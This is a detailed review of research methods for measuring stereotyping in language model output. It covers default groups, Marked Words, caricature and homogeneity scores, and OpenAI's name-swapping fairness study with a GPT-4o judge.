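The results for gender are more consistent. In all three gap-filling models, adding "Asian" raised perplexity less reliably in sentences about women (0.58 to 0.72) than in those about men (0.80 to 0.90). In the other three models, mentions of queerness were also less unexpected, on average, for women. This matches the news text, in which writers mentioned race more often for women than for men in every group except white people. Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez suggest that being a woman is already a marked attribute and adds to the effect of the others. This part of the markedness prediction has fairly good support,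 but there is no similarly good support for the part a detection method would need, which is a way to tell the default race or sexuality from the others.

### Who appears when the prompt names nobody

Another way to look for a default is to leave the group out of the prompt and see which group the output depicts. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) recounts that Ghosh and Caliskan did this in 2023 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked for "a person", the images most resembled light-skinned Western men.

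In *Laissez-Faire Harms*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) discovered the default group from 500,000 short stories and similar texts generated by ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and PaLM 2. The 100 prompts described Americans at school, at work or in relationships, without mentioning race, gender or sexuality. Half of the prompts were neutral, and the other half included a character with more power and one with less, such as a star student who helps a struggling one.

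The researchers estimated race from first names, using Florida voter records in which 27 million people had stated their race. About 72% of the people named Maria in their data are Latine, so each Maria in a story added 0.72 to the Latine count. White people are about 59% of the population, but 71% to 84% of the characters in the neutral stories were white, depending on the model and the setting. Women were slightly more common than men. Fewer than 3% of the romantic stories were about couples other than a man and a woman.

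The table shows how often some of the names appeared in the school stories, for all five models together.

| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Juan | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Amari | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria rarely appears except as a struggling student, a role in which she appears more than twice as often as Sarah. Amari, a name used mostly by Black Americans, is an exception, but only PaLM 2 wrote about Amari as a star student. Shieh and colleagues also report some enormous ratios. In Claude 2.0's stories, for example, Latino boys were 1,309 times more likely to be struggling students than star students. Such ratios arise when a group almost never appears as star students, so the counts are more reliable.

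The default also changed with the setting. White women were over-represented as star students in all five models, and white men were over-represented in the more powerful role at work. A detection method that used one default gender for both settings would be wrong in one of them.

These counts show who is common, which isn't quite the same as who is unmarked. Identifying who is unmarked also requires looking at what the stories explain. In one story by Claude 2.0, John is the star of his Spanish class and tutors Maria, who has recently moved from Mexico and is struggling even though Spanish is her first language. The story gives no origin for John. The estimates of race are also rough, since a Black character named John counts as mostly white. And every prompt used the word "American", which models may already associate with white people, according to research cited by Cheng and colleagues.

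Newer models still have strong defaults, at least in some kinds of story. *Neutrality Bites* (2026) examined 23,800 animal stories written by six models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5. The models used "it" or avoided gender in 57% of the stories. In the rest, 9,673 of the animals were male and 513 were female. GPT-5.1 made the animal male in 65% of its stories, compared with 40% for people who completed similar stories. Mistral wrote only nine stories with a female animal, and the animal was a cat in all nine.

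Women slightly outnumbered men in the stories about people, while female animals were almost absent. The models and prompts differ, so this could have several causes. For example, developers may have trained models to balance the genders of human characters but not of animals. If so, a default can disappear from the texts that researchers usually check and persist in others.

### Could a program choose the default?

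None of these tests could be added to Marked Words without changes. The CLIP test comes closest to the linguistic idea of markedness, because it compares a person's known group with whether the caption mentions it, but it needs pictures. Researchers could make a similar comparison in text by using two kinds of prompt. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) contains examples of both. One asks for a story about a person with a certain job without specifying their identity, while the other also requires the story to state the protagonist's gender, race, religion and sexual orientation.

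The first kind of prompt would show how often a model mentions a person's group unasked, and the second would show which groups its characters belong to. Suppose 70% of the protagonists are white and 10% are Black when the model has to state their race, but without that requirement 1% of stories call someone white and 5% call someone Black. The model would then be mentioning race for about one white character in 70 and one Black character in two, which makes white the default. This assumes that requiring the model to state race doesn't change whom it writes about, but it may well do so. Le Jeune and colleagues, who also compare unmarked groups across languages, ask the model to reveal details such as ethnicity and religion in its stories, so their prompt can't show what the model would have left out.

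A simpler solution is to use texts without a group label as the baseline, as Bombieri and colleagues did when they compared posts by "a person" with posts by people with disabilities. The researcher then doesn't have to name a default, and can collect a new baseline for each model, language and topic. But the unlabelled texts describe a mix of groups. If four fifths of their characters are white and the rest are not, the baseline already contains some of the words that the method is meant to find. Adding any label also changes the text somewhat, as Tan and colleagues saw even with the label "white", so the default group would look slightly marked as well.

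A program can find which group a model treats as the default, but even a perfect measurement wouldn't show which group has higher status. A person still has to judge that, because the definition of a stereotype used in this research depends on power. In Shieh and colleagues' stories, for example, star students were more often women, but that doesn't make women the more powerful sex in American society.

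In the meantime, researchers can check how much their choice of default group matters by running Marked Words several times with a different default. If "resilience" distinguishes Black women from every other group, the finding doesn't depend on who counts as unmarked. In the invented example, "tea" would drop off the Middle Eastern list if the default changed from white people to Asian people.

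## How are caricature and sameness measured when no single word gives the stereotype away?

A model can stereotype a group without overusing any particular word. Suppose it writes as a nonbinary person, and one comment praises authenticity, the next celebrates self-expression and a third calls for inclusive spaces. All three are about identity, but Marked Words counts each word separately and may list none of the words they use.

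Some researchers therefore use embeddings to compare the meaning of whole texts. They measure how far a model's answer strays from its topic towards the group it is portraying, or how much the model's texts about one group resemble each other.

### Caricature

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, developed a measure of caricature for researchers who use language models to simulate people, for example in opinion surveys. The title stands for the context, model, persona and topic that define each simulation. They call an answer a caricature if a program can tell it apart from the default answer and it exaggerates the group's typical traits at the expense of the topic.

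For example, in GPT-4's comments on how to read guitar music, the nonbinary persona described learning to read music as an empowering journey of self-expression that "transcends the limits of gender", while the male persona recommended a guide for its clear steps. In the comments on cars, the nonbinary persona appreciated gender-neutral designs, and the male persona had just bought a Ford Mustang.

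People from different groups disagree about some topics, so an answer that reflects the persona is not necessarily a caricature. The method therefore tests separately for difference and exaggeration.

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang's method needs three sets of texts. To study how GPT-4 writes about health as an Asian person, they first have it continue the sentence "An Asian person posted the following comment on health to an online forum". They then replace "An Asian person" with "A person", which gives comments on health with no group specified. They call this the default-persona simulation, though they acknowledge that "person" is not a neutral baseline. Finally, they restore the group and leave out the topic, which gives comments written as an Asian person on any subject. They call this the default-topic simulation.

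The researchers then train a classifier on 80% of the texts to separate the answers from the ordinary comments by their embeddings, and test it on the rest. There are as many answers as comments, so guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier does no better than that, the persona has made no detectable difference and the answers can't be caricatures.

To measure exaggeration, the program builds a semantic axis, a direction in the space of embeddings that runs from the topic to the group. It uses the same log-odds test as Marked Words to find the words that distinguish the comments without a topic from the comments without a group. For an Asian person writing about business cases, the group's words include "culture", "stereotypes" and "diversity", and the topic's words include "project", "solution" and "business". The program gives each word the average embedding of the sentences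 that contain it and computes

$$V=\bar{g}-\bar{t}$$

Here $\bar{g}$ is the average embedding of the group's words, and $\bar{t}$ is the average embedding of the topic's words. A text has a higher cosine similarity with the axis $V$ when it is closer to the group's typical language. It can score high without containing any of the listed words, as long as its meaning is similar.

Raw similarities are hard to interpret, so the researchers place each answer on a scale between the two defaults:

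$$\text{exaggeration}=\frac{c_{\text{answer}}-c_{\text{default persona}}}{c_{\text{default topic}}-c_{\text{default persona}}}$$

Each $c$ is the average cosine similarity between a set of texts and the axis. Suppose this average is 0.10 for the default persona, 0.60 for the default topic and 0.40 for the answers. The score is then (0.40 − 0.10) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.6. The answers lie 60% of the way from ordinary comments on the topic to what the model writes as a member of the group when it is given no topic.

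The researchers describe the score as lying between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Answers with a similarity of 0.70 would score 1.2, because they would be more typical of the group than the comments without a topic. The score also depends heavily on the default-topic texts. If their similarity were 0.45 instead of 0.60, the original answers would score 0.86.

### What GPT-4 exaggerated

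Cheng, Piccardi and Yang tested GPT-4 in 2023 with 15 personas: five races or ethnicities, three genders, three political outlooks, three ages and a plain "person". For the online forum, they used 30 pairs of topics, one general and one specific, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". They also simulated interviews, using prompts that contained an introduction of the speaker ("I am …") followed by one of 30 contentious questions from Pew opinion surveys. The model generated 100 outputs for each combination.

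The classifier distinguished every persona from the default better than chance. Its average accuracy in the interviews was above 95% for every persona, and on the forum only the comments written as a woman or a man were at all hard to identify. This step therefore ruled out almost no personas, and the researchers ranked them by the exaggeration score alone.

On the forum, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest average scores. In the interviews, the top five were the same except that 80-year-old personas replaced Black personas. The scores for women and men were among the lowest.

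An explanation based on status does not fit conservatives well, because they are neither rare nor powerless in American society. The words at their end of the axis include "government", "responsibility" and "traditional". GPT-4 may exaggerate whenever people associate a label with definite opinions, whether or not the group has low status. The researchers were also surprised that Asian people and women had fairly low scores.

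General, uncontroversial topics produced the most caricature. "Health" scored highest, followed by philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. In a follow-up, the researchers narrowed "health" in five stages, and the scores fell as the topics became more specific. The most specific prompts included a question about the best thing someone had done for their mental health during a very dark period.

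A likely reason is that "health" gives the model so little to write about that the group becomes the most informative part of the prompt. This supports part of the objection to Marked Personas, that a model with nothing else to go on will write about the label. It also suggests asking simulated people specific questions, as the researchers recommend.

OpenAI has since replaced the 2023 version of GPT-4, but researchers can use the method with any model. Kuroki, Tian and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *Shachi* as one of ten tasks for studying simulated agents.

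Cheng, Piccardi and Yang checked the axes in two ways, described in an appendix. They removed one word at a time, rebuilt its end of the axis without it, and found that the word's embedding was always closer to that end than to the other. They also read the word lists and could easily tell which belonged to the group and which to the topic. Both checks are lenient. A word's embedding comes from the same comments as the other words at its end, so it is unlikely to be closer to the opposite end. The study also had no outside raters, so it doesn't show that readers would find the high-scoring comments more caricatured than the low-scoring ones.

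### Why answers written as a woman scored low

When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without an assigned topic, it tended to review household products. One comment said that a new vacuum cleaner had made her cleaning routine much easier. When it wrote as a man, it reviewed laptops and phones. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang recognise the vacuum cleaner comment as a gender stereotype and report others in the answers written as a woman, yet these answers had low exaggeration scores.

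The word lists suggest why. For a nonbinary person, the group's end of the axis consists of words like "gender", "identity" and "binary", which a model can work into a comment on anything. For a woman, the list includes "vacuum", "cleaner", "suction" and "skin". A comment on holiday traditions gets a high score only if it resembles a product review, so it could portray women as devoted hostesses and still score low. The stereotype is in the texts that define the scale, where the formula cannot detect it.

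Marked Words would probably find this stereotype at once, since comparing the women's comments with the men's should put "vacuum" near the top of its word list. It would be less useful for the guitar comments, where the list would include "gender" for the nonbinary writers but wouldn't show whether they said anything about reading music. The exaggeration score does show this, at least roughly, because it falls as a comment moves back towards the topic.

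### Texts that resemble each other

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a paper on the variety of models' output, distinguishes two ways a model can fail to represent the variety of people. It can leave a group out, for example by making most characters in its stories white, or it can include the group but describe its members in the same reductive way. Homogeneity measures are designed to detect the second problem.

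Measures of sameness have a precedent in psychology. People tend to see members of socially subordinate groups as more alike than members of dominant ones, and members of subordinate groups often see their own group this way too. People who see a group as varied are less likely to stereotype its members or discriminate against them.

Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024), in *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, tested GPT-3.5 for the same tendency. In July 2023 they had it write 30-word texts of 13 kinds, including biographies, self-introductions and horror stories, about African, Asian, Hispanic and white American men and women. They collected 500 responses to each prompt, for a total of 52,000 texts.

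For each prompt, the researchers computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of every possible pair of answers. If $e_1$ to $e_n$ are the embeddings, the average is

$$\bar{s}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A set of 500 answers contains 124,750 pairs. The two most similar stories about African American men both began "In a world divided by prejudice", and both had a hero who overcame stereotypes through compassion. In the least similar pair, one man felt the weight of history on his shoulders, and the other woke up in a world where colour no longer mattered.

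Texts about African Americans were more alike than texts about white Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans, but only 0.04 between women and men. If the similarities follow a bell curve, a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more alike than a random pair about white Americans about 61% of the time, when all four texts are of the same kind. For women and men, the figure would be 51%.

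The reported significance tests are much less informative than these effect sizes. The analysis treats almost 13 million pairs as independent observations, although they come from 52,000 texts and each text occurs in 499 pairs. One unusual story therefore affects hundreds of similarities, so the standard errors must be far too small.

The labels may also distort the comparison. A prompt that names a "white American man" may produce a narrower range of texts than the model would normally write about white men. Lee and colleagues plausibly infer that they may have underestimated the real difference, but the labels could also have inflated the difference they measured. If GPT-3.5 repeats "African American" in its stories more often than "white American", as markedness would predict, that repetition alone makes the stories about African Americans more alike. Lee and colleagues describe no step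 that removes such labels before the comparison.

### Topic, embeddings and settings

GPT-3.5 wrote about hardship more often when it described the non-white groups. This shared theme explains only part of the similarity. When Lee and colleagues looked only at texts about hardship, those about the non-white groups were still more alike, and the same was true of texts on other topics.

The researchers also repeated the analysis with six other ways of computing embeddings, and the difference between white Americans and each of the other groups appeared every time. The effect of gender was less stable. Texts about African American and Hispanic women were always more alike than those about the corresponding men, but for Asian and white Americans the direction depended on the embedding model.

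Agreement among seven versions doesn't rule out a bias they all share. Embedding models also learn from text that people wrote, and they may place two sentences about Black people closer together than two equally different sentences about white people. Researchers could test this with pairs such as "The Black man opened a bakery" and "The Black man joined the navy". If the pair became less similar when "white" replaced "Black", some of the measured sameness would be coming from the embedding model.

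*Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) avoids embeddings altogether. In this study, GPT-4 completed prompts about 18 features of a situation with a single word or expression. The researchers then measured how varied the answers were by the chance that two of them, picked at random, would differ:

$$P_d=1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of answers identical to answer *i*. $P_d$ is 0.18 if the model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and 0.5 if it splits its answers evenly between the two.

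The differences between groups varied across features, and a result could fail to recur when a single word of the prompt changed. This is the most serious evidence against the homogeneity findings, because it suggests that the embeddings produced at least part of them. However, one-word answers lack plots, tone and recurring phrases, where much of the sameness in stories would appear. A fairer test would measure the variety of full stories without embeddings, for example by having people sort them by plot.

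People's judgements would also be useful because embedding scores can differ from them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, 2026) compared 25 measures of similarity on the output of 18 recent models. Embedding similarity matched people's judgements of meaning less well than a method that compares texts sentence by sentence. When people judged how alike two answers were, they considered both form and content, which a single embedding score mixes together.

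*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) takes a different approach, in which the people affected first specify which differences matter in their context. It applies this approach to an open-ended story prompt and finds gender bias in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. Measuring diversity this way requires more human judgement, but the judgement is explicit. An embedding model also weighs some differences more than others, but how it does so is hard to see.

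Another possible explanation for the sameness is the way models choose words. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word and draws one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely words. If the difference between groups came from picking likely words too often, a higher temperature should remove it.

Lee (2025), in *Examining the Robustness of Homogeneity Bias to Hyperparameter Adjustments in GPT-4*, tested how temperature affects the similarity of stories written by GPT-4o mini. To avoid labels, Lee showed the model computer-generated faces that people see as Black or white and asked for a 50-word story about the person. The model wrote 50 stories about each of 60 faces, or 3,000 stories per setting. At temperatures from 0 to 1.5, stories about Black people were more alike than those about white people, though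 the gap narrowed as the temperature rose. At 2, the highest value OpenAI allows, stories about white people were more alike. Stories about women were more alike than those about men at every temperature.

The reversal probably doesn't count in favour of higher temperatures, because models tend to write nonsense at such settings. In this study, gender had a larger effect than race. The gap between women and men was at least 0.26 standard deviations, while the racial gap was as small as 0.05 at one of the temperatures where it appeared. In the earlier study, race had mattered far more than gender. The two studies differ in the model, the length of the stories, the main embedding model and the use of faces instead of labels, so we can't tell which change is responsible. But whether models flatten race more than gender clearly depends on the set-up.

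Newer models show the basic effect as well. *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had six models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3, write stories about Black and white men and women. Five of the six wrote more similar stories about Black people than about white people, and five wrote more similar stories about women than about men. The models' next-word probabilities differed too little between groups for a narrower choice of words to explain the sameness of the stories about Black people. The sameness seems to arise over whole stories rather than from word to word, which would explain why changing the temperature does so little.

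Similarity scores don't show what the texts have in common. Suppose a model makes every woman a nurse and every man an engineer but varies everything else equally. The stories about women would be roughly as similar to each other as the stories about men, so a homogeneity measure would show no difference, while Marked Words would list "nurse" and "engineer". Now suppose the model gives every Black woman the same story of doubt, struggle and triumph but words it differently each time. The word list might be short and unremarkable, and a similarity score would be more likely to reveal the pattern. A researcher would still have to read the high-scoring stories to learn whether they shared a stereotype or only an opening line.

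### Answers from people who belong to the group

The comparisons so far are between model-written texts, so they can't reveal a portrayal that is equally flat for everyone. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared models with people instead. They recruited 3,200 Americans and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

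In the summer of 2023, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two open models with seven billion parameters each, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna. They collected 100 answers per question from each source for each identity. They removed explicit identity words and used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of insiders or of outsiders imitating them. The measures were based on embeddings, on words and two-word phrases, or on a multiple-choice version of each answer.

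One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons per identity on this question. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 23 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for nonbinary people. Political questions gave 48 comparisons per identity, and the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 15 for white people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 32 for nonbinary people, 27 for Generation Z and 26 for women. On more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic, the persona made little difference.

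Wang and colleagues suggest that the result for white people arises because they are the norm. White Americans rarely mention their own race, so text that calls someone white often comes from other people, and a model trained on it will learn how others see white people. Being unmarked would then put a group at a disadvantage in this respect, which Marked Words can't test if it uses white people as the baseline. People with impaired vision and nonbinary people may instead be misrepresented because others write about them so often. When prompted for views on immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 produced a response about being unable to fully see the images of crowds at the border.

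One weakness of the comparison is that the models and the outsiders had to speak as someone they were not, whereas the insiders answered as themselves. Some of the resemblance could come from this task, since anyone playing a role tends to mention it. That wouldn't make the models better substitutes for the people they portray, but it makes the researchers' explanation, which is based on the training data, less certain.

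The study also found that, by nearly every measure of variety, all four models gave less varied answers than people did, for almost every identity. In 100 answers, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically covered only three of the five multiple-choice options. That figure should be treated with caution, because people chose the options that matched their own answers, while GPT-3.5 sorted the models' answers. Measures that didn't involve this sorting showed the same lack of variety.

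For example, the models often described being nonbinary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected. One nonbinary participant, however, described using both "he" and "they" and called this "a bit complicated". A comparison between groups might well identify "pronouns" as a distinctive word for nonbinary people, but it wouldn't show how much of the group's variety the models had left out.

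The white and male personas were flat too, so these results don't establish that models flatten marked groups more than unmarked ones. Wang and colleagues argue that flattening does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as one-dimensional, but this argument rests on history rather than on the measurements.

They also predict that newer models will have the same problem as long as training rewards the likeliest continuation of online text. Later evidence partly supports this prediction. Qiu compared models released between 2024 and 2026 and found that answers from the same model had become more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. That study didn't compare social groups, so it can't show whether some groups lost more variety than others.

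Raising the temperature again helped little. At 1.4, GPT-4 used as many unusual words and phrases as people did, but only because it had started to write nonsense, and its answers were still less varied in meaning than theirs. Replacing a label such as "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre worked better for some groups. The answers often moved closer to those of Black participants, though not for Black men with Llama 2. Names helped less for white men and women.

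Researchers who only want a wide range of answers may not need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues compared personas based on race, gender or age with personas based on personality types, political views, star signs or short invented biographies, which included details such as owning a cat named George. No model needed a race, gender or age label to reach its widest range, and the biographies produced the widest range on three of the four models.

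## Can a language model describe the differences between groups itself?

Word lists and similarity scores can show that a model writes differently about two groups, but someone still has to read the texts to find out how they differ. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) had another language model, GPT-4o, do this reading. It compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names, judged whether the differences were harmful stereotypes, and described them in plain English.

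First-person fairness here means fairness towards the person using the chatbot. Cheng and colleagues asked a model to describe an imaginary member of a group. Here the group member is the user, who usually asks about something unrelated to gender or race, such as a cover letter or a bug in a program. The objection that the prompt invites stereotypes therefore applies much less.

### Replaying real requests

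ChatGPT can store a user's first name through Memory, a feature that keeps details the user mentions, or through Custom Instructions, where users describe themselves. In 2024 it had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

Eloundou and colleagues collected 1.1 million opening messages from real English-language chats and had OpenAI's models answer them again with different names stored for the user. They used only the opening message because a user's later messages depend on the chatbot's first reply. The design follows a 2004 experiment in which the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications. Applications with names like Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with names like Lakisha or Jamal.

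The researchers used 30 common American names to compare women and men. They used another 320 names to compare races, which Americans associate with Asian, Black, Hispanic or white women or men. They also sorted the messages into 66 tasks, such as "write a story" and "debug code". These tasks cover only about 30% of requests, so the researchers drew a separate random sample of 100,000 messages of every kind.

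The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge so that they did not have to read private chats. Human raters would also have been expensive. For a small check later, the researchers paid raters 50 cents per judgement and asked 40 people about most pairs of answers. At that rate, rating one pair for each of the 1.1 million messages would have cost $22 million.

### Subtracting chance

One message asked for project ideas for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT picks its words partly at random, so if it suggests education projects to a woman and engineering projects to a man, the difference may be due to chance rather than a stereotype.

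For each pair of answers, the judge chooses among three statements. Giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, or the opposite assignment would be, or neither would. The program then checks who actually received which answer. It counts a forward stereotype if the answers went to the users the stereotype would predict, and a reverse stereotype if they went the other way round. The score for a message is

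$$h=P(\text{forward})-P(\text{reverse})$$

Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that ignores names and gives education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets education projects and the man gets engineering projects. In another 25% the reverse happens, and in the remaining 50% both get the same kind. Counting only forward stereotypes would give this unbiased chatbot a bias rate of 25%, while subtracting the reverse ones gives a rate of zero.

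The same reasoning works for other proportions. If women receive education projects with probability *p* and men with probability *q*, and the judge calls every mixed pair a stereotype, then

$$h=p(1-q)-q(1-p)=p-q$$

With *p* at 60% and *q* at 40%, forward stereotypes make up 36% of pairs and reverse ones 16%, so the score is the difference, 20%. It measures how much more often women than men receive the answer that the stereotype assigns to women. The overall score is the average over many messages. In a finite sample, chance alone gives a score near zero rather than exactly zero, which is one reason the researchers needed so many messages.

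A single message is not informative. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request for ECE projects, the answers for the two names followed the same distribution. An average across messages could also hide stereotypes if some messages produced the opposite pattern, such as advising Steve to become a nurse more often than Nancy. The researchers rarely found such messages, so this probably made little difference.

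### Why the judge must not know who got which answer

In an early version of the test, the researchers told the judge which answer had gone to which group. The judge then labelled nearly every difference, however trivial, a harmful stereotype. When the researchers swapped the groups, it often gave the same label. The two labels cannot both be right, because if giving a woman the education projects fits a stereotype, giving them to a man does not.

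The subtraction would not work with a judge like this. In the ECE example, the judge would label both kinds of mixed pair as forward stereotypes, so a chatbot that ignored names would score 50% instead of zero.

The solution was to hide the groups from the judge. The judge has to say which answer the stereotype would assign to a woman, and the program, which alone has the group labels, checks whether that assignment is correct. If a difference has nothing to do with gender, the judge can only guess, so any stereotypes it wrongly reports should be forward and reverse about equally often.

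To remove clues about the user's group, the researchers also replaced the user's name with a placeholder wherever an answer repeated it, and excluded messages that revealed the user's gender or race. They analysed refusals separately because the judge tended to report a harmful stereotype when the chatbot had refused one user and answered the other, even if it refused both groups equally often.

The judge also favoured one position in the list of options, whichever answer was there. The researchers therefore asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time, and used the lower of the two probabilities. If the judge gave a stereotype a probability of 90% in one order and 30% in the other, they used 30%.

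Hiding the groups makes the test depend on the judge's own knowledge of stereotypes, which Marked Words does not need. The researchers supplied no labelled examples or lexicon, but GPT-4o can only match answers to groups using associations it learned in training. Those associations function like a lexicon, except that nobody can read them. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss biases that people would notice.

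### The rates in 2024

The study covered six models that OpenAI has since replaced, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. On the random sample of chats, the gender score was below 0.1% for every model. Scores were higher for open-ended tasks and highest for writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored above 2%. The other models scored below 1% on every task.

These rates are low, but chance alone doesn't explain them. If the names had made no difference, forward and reverse stereotypes would have been about equally common in GPT-4o mini's answers. Across the 66 tasks, reverse stereotypes were only about a tenth as common as forward ones.

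Stereotypes were also about twice as common when ChatGPT stored the name in Memory as when it stored the name in Custom Instructions. This is probably because the message introducing the Custom Instructions told the model that the profile was irrelevant to 99% of requests and to ignore it unless the request was directly related.

The rates were roughly 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards the kinds of answer developers prefer. The researchers compared four models before and after this stage on 19 sets of messages, mostly tasks chosen for showing bias, and the rate fell in every case. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the early version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa that this was a ratio of adults to infants, and told one named Anthony that it had to do with chromosomes and genetic algorithms. The finished model told both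 that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

This example suggests that part of the improvement came from better answers in general. A model that answers the question correctly is guessing less, so the user's name has less chance to affect the answer. That would also explain why stories, which have no correct answer, kept the highest rates.

In most domains, the judge found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. The exception was travel, where the models were, for example, slightly more likely to recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian name. The researchers also compared women and men within each race and found the most gender stereotyping among white names and the least among Asian ones. This may only mean that the models identify the gender of names like Heather and Scott more easily than that of names like Ngoc and Khoa.

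A further experiment replaced the names with statements such as "I'm a woman. I live in Canada." Women's scores were lower than with names, whereas studies of personas found more stereotypes with labels than with names. The two results are hard to compare because the baseline here was a user who said only that they lived in Canada, rather than a man, so one would expect a smaller difference anyway.

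### Differences in plain English

The stereotype score is only a number, so Eloundou and colleagues developed a four-step "bias enumeration algorithm" to find out how the answers differ.

First, GPT-4o reads seven messages at a time, each with two answers, one to a user from each group, and proposes differences that occur more than once. Each proposal is limited to six words, because early versions were too specific to apply to other chats. The instructions label the two groups "Model A" and "Model B", so GPT-4o isn't told that it is comparing answers to women and men.

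After many such rounds, GPT-4o rewrites the proposals as questions, such as "Which model uses simpler language?", and merges those that mean the same thing. It then applies every remaining question to every pair of answers, again in both orders. The program keeps the differences that are statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction for the number of questions.

The third step makes the method expensive. With 50 questions and 100,000 pairs, for example, the judge would have to make 10 million comparisons.

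The algorithm follows earlier work by Zhong and colleagues (2022) and Findeis and colleagues (2024), who also used language models to describe how sets of texts differ. Zou and colleagues (2015) used a similar procedure in which people, not a model, proposed the differences.

The table shows some of the differences in GPT-4o mini's answers. Each percentage is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the answer to that group, with ties split equally, so 50% means no difference.

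| Requests | Female-sounding names | Male-sounding names |
|---|---|---|
| All chats | simpler language (52.1%), more concise (51.3%) | more context (51.4%), more specific examples (51.3%) |
| Stories | female pronouns for the main character (52.7%), more emotion (52.1%) | darker tone (51.8%), more dramatic tone (50.8%) |
| Performance reviews | simpler format (51.3%) | more formal tone (52.4%), longer (51.6%) |
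| Debugging code | simpler language (51.0%) | more technical (50.9%) |
| Restaurants | more emotive expressions (52.5%), cosy or intimate recommendation (51.2%) | fewer superlatives (51.6%) |

Such phrases are more informative than a list of words. Marked Words might return "she" and "heart" for the stories, and a researcher would have to infer that the main characters were women with more feelings. The judge can also combine synonyms and use word order. Comparing women and men also needs no default group, but for race the researchers compared each group only with white people.

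The differences are very small. A share of 52.1% means the judge chose the woman's answer as the simpler one 4.2 percentage points more often than the man's. With 100,000 pairs and no ties, chance would rarely move a share more than 0.3 points from 50%, so the algorithm can detect differences that no user would notice.

GPT-4o also rated individual answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the ratings did not differ significantly between groups. This is compatible with the finding that men received more context and more examples, because GPT-4o rated one answer at a time, on a scale from 1 to 5, and small differences are easier to detect when two answers are side by side.

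### Do people agree with the judge?

Eloundou and colleagues compared the judge's ratings with those of 454 people, recruited online from countries where English is a primary language. The messages came from two public collections of chats. For each comparison, the researchers selected about 50 pairs of answers that covered the whole range of the judge's ratings, and asked 40 people about each pair. For each stereotype comparison, half of the raters came from each of the two groups. The researchers also tested two of the differences that the algorithm often listed, asking 50 people about each pair.

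The raters didn't know which answer had gone to which group either. Their average rating for a pair could range from −1, if everyone saw a reverse stereotype, to 1, if everyone saw a forward one. The table compares these averages with the judge's ratings.

| What they rated | Correlation | Pairs rated in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Gender stereotypes | 0.86 | 90% |
| Stereotypes, Asian and white names | 0.75 | 68% |
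| Stereotypes, Black and white names | 0.67 | 74% |
| Stereotypes, Hispanic and white names | 0.34 | 42% |
| Simpler language | 0.48 | 58% |
| More technical terminology | 0.67 | 76% |

Agreement on gender was strong and similar for female and male raters. In one pair, ChatGPT's joke about oil demand mentioned a designer handbag for Kimberly and a sports car for Robert. The judge gave this a stereotype score of 1.00, and people gave it 0.78.

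In another pair, Kimberly and James had each asked for a short biography of someone who loves books. The two texts were nearly the same, except that one said "her" and the other "his". The judge gave this pair 0.94, but people gave it 0.10. The pronouns probably revealed which answer had gone to the woman, so the judge scored too high, as it had before the researchers hid the groups. If so, the rates for stories may also be too high, because the most common difference between stories was the main character's pronouns.

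OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), states that the judge's answers on gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time. This figure appears to be the one in the table's last column. It means the judge and the average rater leaned the same way on nine pairs out of ten, not that they agreed on whether each pair was harmful.

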